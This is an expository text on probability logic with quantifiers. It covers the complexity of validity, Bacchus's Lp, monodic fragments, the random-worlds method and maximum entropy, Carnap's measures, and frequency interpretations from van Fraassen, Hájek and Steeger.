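A single well-chosen relation is enough to define addition and multiplication from 0 and "the next number". For any arithmetical statement, we can therefore write a formula that means "if the events form such a grid, and this relation defines addition and multiplication, then the statement holds". The formula is valid exactly when the statement is true.

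Real numbers extend the method to sets. We can code a set of numbers as the sum of the probabilities of its rows, so that {0, 2} becomes 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. A quantifier over real numbers then does the work of a quantifier over sets. (Sets that leave out only finitely many numbers need separate treatment.)

The half of the probability that lies outside the grid encodes collections of sets. A set belongs to the collection if some object has an event in that half whose probability is the set's code. These codes must be irrational, because the grid already requires events with certain rational probabilities. An uncountable domain can represent uncountable collections. A valid formula must be true in every model, so it must hold for every collection that a model can represent, which corresponds to the opening quantifier of a Π²₁ statement.

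For type 1 structures, the objects also serve as the worlds. The event of x is the set of objects u for which R(x, u) is true. This requires a binary predicate, because unary predicates divide the objects into only finitely many kinds.

### Removing arithmetic and real variables

Abadi and Halpern's proofs relied on adding and multiplying probabilities. In the propositional case, giving up multiplication lowers the complexity of satisfiability from ∃ℝ to NP. With quantifiers, however, Speranski and Grefenshtein proved that validity is still Π²₁-complete even in a very restricted language. Its basic formulas can only state that two probabilities are equal or that a probability is at most a, where a is a variable for a real number, and its weight terms apply only to formulas without quantifiers or other weight terms.

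The quantifiers over objects make up for the missing arithmetic. For example, "y is half as probable as x" can be written as "there are two non-overlapping, equally probable events whose union is as probable as x, and y is as probable as one of them." Using three such events expresses "a third as probable."

Giving up variables for real numbers does lower the complexity, to Π¹₁. A Π¹₁ statement begins with "for every set of numbers" and then has quantifiers over numbers only. The reason for the drop is a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem: without real variables, any sentence that has a model has a countable one, and a set of natural numbers can code a countable model. With real variables, this fails. The sentence

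∀a (0 ≤ a ≤ 1 → ∃x (w(U(x)) = a))

has models, but all of them have uncountably many objects, because each probability a needs its own object.

| Variables for real numbers | Models considered | Validity problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | Π²₁-complete |
| Yes | Countable only | Equivalent to truth in second-order arithmetic |
| No | All, or countable only | Π¹₁-complete |

The table applies to type 1 structures with a binary predicate and to type 2 structures with a unary one. Even the complexity in its last line is far beyond any system with finite proofs. But Speranski and Grefenshtein note that Π¹₁ is also the limit of what reasonable systems with infinitely long proofs can capture. Rules with infinitely many premises, such as those of Tomović and colleagues, can therefore give a complete system for a language without real variables, but not for Halpern's full language.

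The lower bounds on the complexity of validity still hold for more general models that allow non-discrete or world-dependent measures, provided that all probabilities are real numbers.

### Probabilities from other number systems

Bacchus gives up that last condition. In Lp, probabilities can belong to any totally ordered field. Every such field contains the rational numbers, so rational probabilities are still available, and some also contain infinitesimals. The measures must be finitely additive but need not be countably additive. The axioms for weight terms resemble those of AX1, and the only rule of inference is modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ).

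With this change, a complete system is possible. First-order axioms can state that the numbers form an ordered field and that the weights are additive, so the models are ordinary first-order structures with two sorts, objects and numbers, and Gödel's completeness theorem applies. It would not apply if the numbers had to be the reals, because no first-order axioms exclude every other number system. Bacchus's short account of Lp states a completeness result for domains of bounded size, with an axiom of finiteness, while Halpern credits Bacchus's thesis with a version that has no such bound.

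The sentence F no longer guarantees a finite domain, because r can be infinitesimal, and infinitely many objects can each have at least that much weight. The grid may also continue past all the ordinary rows to rows with infinitesimal probability, which stand for "numbers" greater than every natural number. The formula for an arithmetical truth may be false in such a model, and then it is no longer valid.

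Bacchus obtains completeness by admitting more models, which leaves fewer valid formulas to prove. Formulas that are valid only for real-valued probabilities remain unprovable in his system. Halpern keeps real values, accepts an incomplete system, and compares this to Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. A great many arithmetical truths follow from those axioms, but not all. Every statement true in all models of the axioms, including non-standard models with infinitely large "numbers", can be proved from them, but few people would take this to mean that the axioms capture all of arithmetic.

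The same attitude seems right for probability. If a conclusion fails only in models with infinitesimal probabilities, that is no reason to doubt it when the probabilities are proportions of marbles. Bacchus's theorem still shows that an unprovable conclusion must depend on some property of the real numbers, or of the measures on them, that the axioms leave out. The choice also makes no difference to many everyday inferences. For example, Nilsson's bounds are provable in Lp. Laskey (2009) likewise takes probabilities from a real closed field, to stay within first-order logic with axioms.

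### One free variable at a time

Another way to recover completeness is to keep real-valued probabilities and restrict the formulas. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Monodic Fragments of Probabilistic First-order Logic* (2014), do this for type 2 structures. A formula is monodic if it has no variables for real numbers and each comparison of weight terms in it has at most one free variable. "Every dog owner probably knows a vet" is monodic:

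∀x (DogOwner(x) → w(∃y (Vet(y) ∧ Knows(x, y))) > 1/2).

Only x is free in the inequality, because ∃y binds y inside the weight term. The restriction excludes probabilities about two particular objects, as in "any two people who arrive at a party together and both wear rings are probably married". It also excludes comparisons between objects, such as "children are more likely than their parents to use a smartphone".

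Limiting the number of free object variables is not enough to make a complete proof system possible. If the language has real variables, a formula can still be used to compare objects indirectly, as in "for every x and r, if x has property A with probability r, then some y has it with probability r/2." Jung and colleagues proved that no complete system is possible for a language that allows such comparisons.

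They proved that a complete system for monodic formulas without equality needs only first-order logic, the laws of ordered fields, the familiar principles of non-negativity, additivity and equal probability for equivalent formulas, and two more axioms.

| Axiom | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| φ → w(φ) = 1, if all predicates in φ are inside weight terms | Truths about probability are certain |
| w(∃x φ(x)) > 0 → ∃x (w(φ(x)) > 0) | If it has positive probability that something is φ, then some object has a positive probability of being φ |

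The condition in the first line is necessary because a statement true at one world may be false at others. If all the marbles are black at the actual world, it doesn't follow that they are certain to be black. The axiom does hold for claims about probability, since all worlds share one measure. The second axiom replaces Halpern's limit on the size of the domain. It is another form of the earlier principle for discrete measures, that if φ has probability 1 for each object, then ∀x φ has probability 1.

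The completeness proof relies on a finite description of a model. An object's type lists which of the relevant one-variable formulas are true of it, and for a given sentence there are finitely many types. Each world is described by the set of types that occur in it, and a further record gives each object's type in each world. Whether the sentence has a model then depends on whether ordinary first-order logic allows each described world and, separately, on whether a finite system of polynomial inequalities has a solution that provides the weights. The proof also shows that every monodic sentence that has a model has one with finitely many worlds.

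Monodic logic contains first-order logic, so it is undecidable, but it becomes decidable if we restrict its first-order part to a suitable decidable language. One such language has only unary predicates. Without the monodic condition, a single unary predicate is enough to make the logic Π²₁-complete. Another suitable language is the guarded fragment, in which a quantifier ranges only over objects that stand in some stated relation, as in "everyone whom x knows". Adding monodic probability to the guarded fragment (without names for objects) keeps the decision problem in 2EXPTIME.

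Even the monodic fragment has no complete proof system if it includes equality. Let c name an object, and suppose that c has a positive probability of being the winner, that every object is at least as likely as c to be the winner, and that there is certainly at most one winner. These conditions are all monodic, though the last needs equality, and together they force the domain to be finite, as F does, which rules out a complete system.

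### The order of the quantifiers

Speranski, in *On the decision problem for quantified probability logics* (2025), instead studies the order of the quantifiers. The language has no variables for real numbers, all quantifiers over objects come at the front of the sentence, and weight terms apply to quantifier-free formulas. A mechanical procedure can decide whether a sentence is valid, for both type 1 and type 2 structures, if every "for all" comes before every "there is", but no procedure can do so in general if "there is" comes first.

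An example for type 2 structures shows why the ∀∃ order is manageable:

∀x ∃y (w(U(y)) > w(U(x))).

If this sentence is false in some model, that model has an object a such that no object is more likely than a to be U. The sentence stays false if we discard every other object. The worlds then differ only in whether a is U, so we can merge them into at most two. In general, 2ᴺ worlds are enough, where N is the number of atomic sentences about the objects we keep. An invalid ∀∃ sentence therefore fails in some model below a calculable size, and deciding whether a given sentence fails in such a model is a problem about finitely many real numbers. For type 1 structures, discarding objects would also discard their weight, so Speranski first translates the sentence into the type 2 language.

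The proof that the ∃∀ order is undecidable uses finite graphs, which consist of points and lines that join some pairs of points. We represent each point by an object, whose event contains one world of its own and one world for each line that ends at the point. Two different points are joined exactly when their events overlap, or in symbols

0 < w(U(x) ∧ U(y)) < w(U(x) ∨ U(y)).

The second inequality excludes the case where x and y are the same point. André Nies had proved in 1996 that no procedure decides which ∃∀ sentences are true of all finite graphs, and this formula transfers the result to probabilities.

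The two kinds of restriction allow different sentences. The ∀∃ example above is not monodic because it compares two objects, while a monodic sentence can alternate its quantifiers any number of times. Ordinary first-order logic has the same boundary between ∀∃ and ∃∀ if it contains a binary predicate, but with only unary predicates it is decidable whatever the quantifier order. With probability over worlds, the boundary appears with just one unary predicate.

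## Can probability over worlds be read as relative frequency?

The simplest way to get a probability from a finite set of worlds is to give every world the same weight. The probability of φ is then the share of worlds where φ is true, which is a relative frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes this as the classical idea of de Moivre and Laplace, who divided the number of favourable cases by the total number of cases.

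Counting the worlds HH, HT, TH and TT gives the probabilities for two fair, independent tosses. For the uneven weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, we need ten worlds: five copies of HH, one of HT and two each of TH and TT. The five HH worlds agree on both tosses but can differ in something the language doesn't mention, such as the weather. A counting model is a finite model whose worlds have equal weight and may repeat.

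### When counting is enough

Every satisfiable linear formula with rational coefficients has a counting model. The proof starts from the linear system for the weights of the worlds. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (Pacuit and Sack, 2009) presents a version of the language in which the coefficients are rational.

1. If the system has a solution, it has a rational one. Eliminating the unknowns one at a time leaves rational bounds on the last of them. If any real number meets these bounds, so does some rational number. We choose one, substitute it and work backwards through the other unknowns.
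2. Write the rational weights with a common denominator N, as m₁/N, m₂/N and so on.
3. Take N worlds, with m₁ copies of the first truth assignment, m₂ of the second and so on.

In the earlier example where p ∨ q has probability 6/7 and p → q has probability 5/7, one solution has weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The counting model has seven worlds. Both p and q are true at four, only p at two, and neither at one. So p ∨ q is true at six worlds, p → q at five and q at four.

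So a linear formula is valid in all probability models exactly when it is valid in all counting models. The axioms of Fagin and colleagues are therefore complete both for degrees of belief and for frequencies in finite populations, and no single formula of their language distinguishes the two. An infinite set of formulas can distinguish them. For example, the formulas w(p) ≥ r for every rational r below 1/√2 and w(p) ≤ r for every rational r above it together require p to have probability 1/√2, which no counting model can satisfy because a proportion of a finite population is always rational.

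### Without repeats, or with products

Suppose no two worlds may have the same truth assignment. If p is the only atomic sentence, there are at most two worlds, and counting them can only give p probability 0, 1/2 or 1. The formula w(p) = 1/3 then has no counting model. Adding an unrelated atomic sentence q to the language gives it one, with one world where p and q are both true, one where only q is true and one where neither is. It would be odd for the consistency of a claim about p to depend on whether the language contains an unrelated sentence, so there is good reason to allow different worlds to have the same truth assignment.

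Multiplying weight terms causes a problem that repeats can't solve. The formula

2 · w(p) · w(p) = 1

requires p to have probability 1/√2. If p were true at m of N worlds, √2 would equal N/m, but √2 is irrational. The negation of the formula is therefore valid in all counting models but not in all probability models. This matters outside logic too, because quantum mechanics uses irrational probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an objection to the classical account in its simple form.

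### The random-worlds method

A counting model can represent almost any opinion, because we choose which worlds to include and how many times to count each one. The random-worlds method of Bacchus and colleagues removes this freedom. It starts from a finite vocabulary of predicates, names and function symbols, and a knowledge base, a set of statements containing everything an agent knows. The worlds of size N are all the ways of interpreting the vocabulary over the objects 1, 2, …, N, and each world counts once. The degree of belief in φ is the number of worlds where both φ and the knowledge base are true, divided by the number where the knowledge base is true.

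Agents seldom know how many objects there are, so the method takes the limit of this share as N grows. Statistics in the knowledge base hold only approximately, to within a small tolerance τ, because if exactly 90% of birds flew, the number of birds would have to be a multiple of ten. The method lets τ go to 0 only after N has gone to infinity, since the opposite order would amount to treating the statistics as exact.

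Suppose we know only that Tweety is a bird and that about 90% of birds fly, with a tolerance τ of 0.02. We can sort the worlds into clusters so that the worlds in a cluster differ only in which object is Tweety. A cluster with 50 birds, 45 of which fly, has 50 worlds, one for each bird that could be Tweety. "Tweety flies" is true at 45 of them, a share of 0.9. In other clusters with 50 birds, 44 or 46 fly, and the share is 0.88 or 0.92. Whatever the number of birds, the share in each cluster lies between 0.88 and 0.92, so the share among all the worlds does too. As τ shrinks, this range narrows to 0.9, which is the degree of belief that Tweety flies.

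Until τ reaches its limit, the answer is usually slightly inaccurate. There are about 15.9 million ways to choose 44 flying birds from 50, but only 2.1 million ways to choose 45 and 0.2 million to choose 46. Tweety therefore flies in about 88.3% of the worlds with 50 birds.

So direct inference follows from this method as a theorem, without a separate rule. The statistic is a frequency among the birds in one world, and the degree of belief is a frequency among the worlds.

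The limit doesn't always exist. Suppose Nixon is the only Quaker Republican, almost all Quakers are pacifists and almost no Republicans are. The degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist tends to 1 if the tolerance for Quakers shrinks much faster, to 0 if the tolerance for Republicans does, and to 1/2 if the two tolerances are always equal. Bacchus and colleagues regard this as a sign that we need to know which generalisation is stronger. Fagin proved that the limit does exist for first-order sentences that contain only predicates if the knowledge base is empty, and noted that these limits form a probability measure on sentences. Each limit is 0 or 1. For instance, "some object is white" is false at only one in 2ᴺ worlds, so its limit is 1.

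### Why most worlds are alike

If we know only that some predicate applies to some objects, the method leads us to expect that it applies to half of them, because there are more ways to choose half of the objects than any other number of them. Given 100 objects, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 but only about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30, so an even split is more than 3,000 times as common. With 1,000 objects, an even split is more than 10³⁵ times as common as a split of 300 to 700.

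The general rule uses entropy. If the vocabulary has only one-place predicates and names, the predicates divide objects into finitely many kinds. Let the proportions of these kinds be p₁, …, pₖ. Their entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ),

which is greatest when all the proportions are equal. The number of worlds with given proportions grows roughly like e^(NH), so when N is large, almost all the worlds that fit the knowledge base have proportions close to those with the highest entropy it allows. The principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes championed, advises choosing these proportions because they add the least information to what we already know. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, by Adam Grove, Halpern and Daphne Koller, establishes the connection with counting. It makes many degrees of belief easier to calculate, but Bacchus and colleagues think it probably doesn't extend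 to relations between objects.

For example, suppose that 10% of animals are birds, 20% of birds are black, and all we know about Clyde is that he is an animal. In most worlds about half of the non-birds are black, so the degree of belief that Clyde is black is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47.

The preference for even splits can give bad advice. Bacchus and colleagues prove that if an individual is the only common member of two classes, where a property has the rates r and s, the degree of belief that the individual has the property is

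rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

Two rates of 80% combine to about 94%, because they support each other. But if Fred, from the earlier example, is the only heavy smoker with high cholesterol, the heart-disease rates of 15% and 9% combine to less than 2%. The formula is Pollock's with a general rate of 1/2, so any rate below 1/2 counts as evidence against heart disease. A doctor who knows that the disease is rare in the general population would have to add that fact to the knowledge base to get a sensible answer.

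### White or not, against white, red or blue

Suppose White is the only predicate and we know nothing about the object named c. Since c is white in half of the worlds, the degree of belief that it is white is 1/2. If we then add the predicates Red and Blue, and the information that every object is exactly one of white, red or blue, the three colours are equally common for c among the worlds. The degree of belief that c is white drops to 1/3, even though we have learned nothing about c and have only introduced words for two ways of not being white.

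Bacchus and colleagues call this a serious problem and consider three replies. The first is to look for a method whose answers don't depend on the vocabulary. This is unlikely to succeed, because *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, by Halpern and Koller, shows that such independence is incompatible with many of the conclusions we want from a theory of default reasoning. Replacing exact degrees of belief with intervals doesn't solve the problem either.

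The second reply is that a choice of vocabulary carries information. Someone who has separate words for red and blue may have reason to treat them as separate possibilities. This is sometimes true, but people also add words for convenience, and it is hard to see why doing that should change their beliefs about white things.

The third reply is to find out which conclusions stay the same when the vocabulary changes. Suppose that half of all birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that we know nothing about Opus. With the predicates Bird and Fly, the degree of belief that Opus is a bird is 1/2. With Bird and FlyingBird, that degree of belief is 2/3, because there are three kinds of object (flying birds, other birds and everything else) and most worlds have roughly equal numbers of each. The degree of belief that Tweety flies is 1/2 with either vocabulary.

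The third reply seems the best. It works for Tweety because new predicates can change the number of clusters, but if about 90% of birds fly in every cluster, the average is still about 90%. A belief based on a known statistic is therefore much safer than one based only on treating unknown cases alike.

### Carnap's two measures

Carnap faced the same choice of weights in his work on inductive logic. His state descriptions say, for every named individual and every predicate, whether the predicate applies. Giving them all the same weight is the random-worlds method without statistics or limits. Another of his measures first gives equal weight to each possible distribution of the properties, without regard to which individuals have them, and then divides that weight equally among the matching state descriptions. Here are both measures for three balls, each white (W) or not (N):

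| State descriptions | First measure, each | Second measure, each |
|---|---|---|
| WWW | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| WWN, WNW, NWW | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| WNN, NWN, NNW | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| NNN | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two balls are white. On the first measure, the probability that the third is white is (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2, the same as before we saw any of them. On the second, it rises from 1/2 to (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, so only the second measure allows us to learn from experience.

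The random-worlds method has the same defect. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly, the degree of belief that a bird outside the sample flies is still 1/2, at least if we represent the sample simply as a set of birds. Bacchus and colleagues report that Carnap apparently lost his enthusiasm for the first measure for this reason. They discuss an alternative, the random-propensities approach, which assumes that birds share an unknown tendency to fly and that all strengths of this tendency are equally likely at first. For a single predicate, this gives Carnap's second measure. But the approach generalizes too readily, since the statement "all giraffes are tall" leads to the conclusion that almost everything is tall.

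Carnap's second measure also comes from counting worlds, in a model with three copies each of WWW and NNN and one of each of the other six, twelve in all. So counting doesn't favour either measure, and we need some other reason to repeat certain worlds.

### Limits along a sequence of trials

Empirical frequencies usually come from repeated trials. Each trial makes every atomic sentence true or false, so an endless series of trials is an infinite list of worlds. The limiting frequency of φ is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the first n trials that make φ true.

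A limiting frequency can be irrational. Let p be true on trial n exactly when n/√2 rounded down is greater than (n − 1)/√2 rounded down. The number of successes in the first n trials is then n/√2 rounded down, so the limiting frequency of p is 1/√2. This sequence satisfies 2 · w(p) · w(p) = 1, which no counting model does.

However, van Fraassen (1977) shows in *Relative Frequencies* that limiting frequencies break two of the usual rules for probability measures. First, they need not be countably additive. Suppose the trials are days, numbered from today, and the events are "it is day 1", "it is day 2" and so on. Each event happens once, so its limiting frequency is 0. But one of them happens every day, so their union has frequency 1, while the sum of their frequencies is 0.

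Second, two events can have limiting frequencies even though their conjunction has none. Van Fraassen credits the argument to Rubin. Divide the days into blocks that end on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so that each block after the first is as long as all the earlier ones together. Let p be true on even days only. Let q have the same truth value as p in odd-numbered blocks and the opposite truth value in even-numbered blocks.

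| Up to day | Frequency of p | Frequency of q | Frequency of p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 16 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11/32 |
| 64 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11/64 |

The frequencies of p and q both have the limit 1/2. The frequency of p ∧ q rises during each odd-numbered block after the first and falls during each even-numbered one. Because the blocks keep doubling in length, this frequency never settles and eventually moves between about 1/6 and 1/3. Schröder and Pattinson's logic of exact probabilities fits this behaviour well, since it allows a conjunction to have no probability even if both its parts do. Limiting frequencies satisfy all its axioms.

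Limiting relative frequencies are finitely additive. If two events never happen together and both have limiting frequencies, their disjunction has a limiting frequency equal to the sum of theirs.

Frequencies can give conditional probabilities when the usual ratio is undefined. Suppose someone tosses a die forever and it lands on an even number only ten times, four of them sixes. The frequency of even numbers is 0, so we can't divide by it, but the frequency of sixes among the even results is 40%.

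### Matching a whole language at once

Every formula of a propositional language has a limiting frequency in a well-chosen sequence of worlds. If we draw worlds independently from a probability measure μ, then by the strong law of large numbers, the frequency of a given event converges to its probability with probability 1. The sequences where this fails for at least one of countably many events still have a total probability of 0. Van Fraassen concludes that some single sequence gives all these events frequencies equal to their probabilities.

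A language with countably many atomic sentences has only countably many formulas. So for every model with a fixed measure in which all formulas have probabilities, there is a sequence of worlds in which each formula's limiting frequency equals its probability. The sequence and the model satisfy the same formulas about these probabilities, including infinite sets of formulas and formulas with products. Limiting frequencies therefore work in both cases where finite counting failed.

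Relative frequencies can't match the probabilities of all events in a larger probability space. Suppose a gun fires an endless series of point-sized bullets at a target, and the probability of hitting a region is proportional to its area. The set of points that the bullets actually hit is countable, so it has area 0 and should have probability 0. Yet every bullet hits a point in that set, so the relative frequency of hitting it is 1.

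### Van Fraassen's possible runs

Van Fraassen's solution is to use many sequences. Each possible world is now a whole run of trials, with its own privileged family of countably many events. A collection of such worlds represents a probability measure if it meets these conditions:

- Every privileged event has a limiting frequency in its world.
- In each world, the privileged events are closed under the connectives, and their frequencies are countably additive wherever a countable union is itself privileged.
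- If an event is privileged in two worlds, it has the same frequency in both.
- The privileged events of all the worlds together form a σ-algebra.

The probability of an event is its frequency in any world where it is privileged. In the target example, the set of points hit in one run has frequency 1 in that run but is not privileged there. In the runs where it is privileged, its frequency is 0.

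Every probability measure has a representation of this kind. For each countable family of events that is closed under the connectives, the law of large numbers provides a run in which each event's relative frequency equals its probability. If an event belongs to several families, their runs therefore all give it the same frequency. The representation makes countable additivity compatible with frequencies, which Kyburg's earlier attempt to define probabilities through frequencies in other possible worlds did not do.

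Probability here is an event's frequency within a world, whereas in a counting model it is the share of worlds in which the event occurs. Other worlds are needed only because no single run can give every event the right frequency.

Van Fraassen calls probability a graded form of possibility, but he doesn't think someone who accepts a physical theory has to believe in other possible worlds. They need only believe that the actual frequencies match those in one of the theory's worlds, for all the events people ever describe and check. There can be only countably many such events, since a language has only countably many expressions.

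Suppose a theory gives a coin probability 1/2 of landing heads, and the coin is tossed every day forever and always lands heads. The theory allows this in a world where heads is not privileged, but van Fraassen holds that if it actually happened, the theory would be false. Otherwise someone could accept the theory without expecting anything about the frequency of heads, and the theory would lose its empirical content.

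This seems too strict when the number of trials is finite. Van Fraassen suggests that our actual beliefs imply that half of all coin tosses land heads, and that these beliefs are false if the proportion is anything else. But if the number of tosses is odd, the proportion can't be exactly half, and that is no evidence against the fairness of coins.

### Hájek's objections

The philosopher Alan Hájek has published fifteen arguments against identifying probabilities with actual finite frequencies, and another fifteen against identifying them with hypothetical infinite ones. On the second view, a coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads if the limiting frequency of heads would be 1/2 in an infinite series of tosses. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger 2022) defends a form of frequentism against these arguments.

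Hájek mainly objects that finite frequencies can't take all the values probability theory allows, such as irrational ones. Frequencies in infinite sequences can, but then a claim about an ordinary coin becomes a claim about what would happen in a bizarre situation nobody could observe.

He also objects that a limiting frequency depends on the order of the trials. If an infinite sequence of tosses alternates between heads and tails, the limiting frequency of heads is 1/2. If the same tosses are reordered by repeatedly taking the next two heads and then the next tail, every toss still appears exactly once, but the limiting frequency of heads is 2/3. Reordering a finite series never changes the frequency of heads. Time provides a natural order for tosses of one coin, but the molecules in a gas don't have one.

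The law of large numbers doesn't determine what would happen in an infinite series of tosses. Under the law, a fair coin's limiting frequency of heads is 1/2 only with probability 1, and an endless run of heads isn't ruled out. The law also relies on probability, which is the notion the frequentist wants to define.

Steeger replies that we should treat the limit as an approximate description of a finite series and ignore the infinite series. The philosopher of science John Norton draws this distinction for limits in physics. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches 0 as the radius r grows. Zero is a good approximation for a very large sphere, even though there is no infinite sphere. As a ball of radius 1 stretches into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, whereas for a lengthening cylinder of radius 1 it approaches 2. Both shapes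 approach the same infinite cylinder, so that cylinder is a poor guide to the ratio for a long ellipsoid. Steeger thinks that reordering poses a similar problem. It gives us reason to distrust the infinite sequence, but not to distrust a suitable limit as a description of actual tosses.

On this view, the probability of heads is 1/2 if a suitable limit has that value and the value is close enough to the actual frequency. The probability can therefore be 1/2 even when the number of tosses is odd. The drawback is that probabilities become approximate descriptions of fairly stable frequencies rather than quantities in the world, and how close is close enough is partly a matter of convention. Steeger accepts this, and starts from Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences to determine which limits are suitable. The proposal covers only repeatable trials and isn't meant to explain someone's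 confidence that it will rain tomorrow.

### Obeying the axioms and justifying the numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Wesley Salmon, distinguishes interpretations that only make the axioms of probability true from those that also let us find out what the probabilities are and use them as a guide. The axioms alone are easy to satisfy. For example, each slice's share of a cake's mass obeys them, though we wouldn't call that share a probability.

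| Reading | Additivity | What determines the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a finite list of worlds | finite and countable | which worlds we list, and how often |
| Random worlds, in the limit | finite, where the limits exist | the knowledge base and the vocabulary |
| Limiting frequency in one sequence | finite, where the limits exist | the results of the trials and their order |
| Van Fraassen's possible runs | finite and countable | a physical theory, which actual frequencies can refute |
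| Steeger's approximations | approximate | actual frequencies and a choice of limit |

The random-worlds method loses countable additivity only in the limit as N goes to infinity. For each number n, the statement "there are exactly n objects" is true only at worlds of size n, so its probability tends to 0. These limits sum to 0, even though every world in the calculation has some finite number of objects.

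For degrees of belief, the method is best justified in cases like Tweety's, where the number comes from a known statistic. Where the number depends on the vocabulary alone, as with the white object, there is little reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The actual results of trials provide firmer support, but they directly support only claims about those trials, and applying them to a new case requires direct inference.

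In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) looks for a frequency justification of personal probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which they give rain a probability of 0.7. Calibration gives some support to the probability axioms. Someone who always gives rain 0.7 and no rain 0.4 can't be calibrated about both, because the two frequencies add up to 1. But calibration doesn't settle which numbers to use. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 1 before every wet day and 0 before every dry one.
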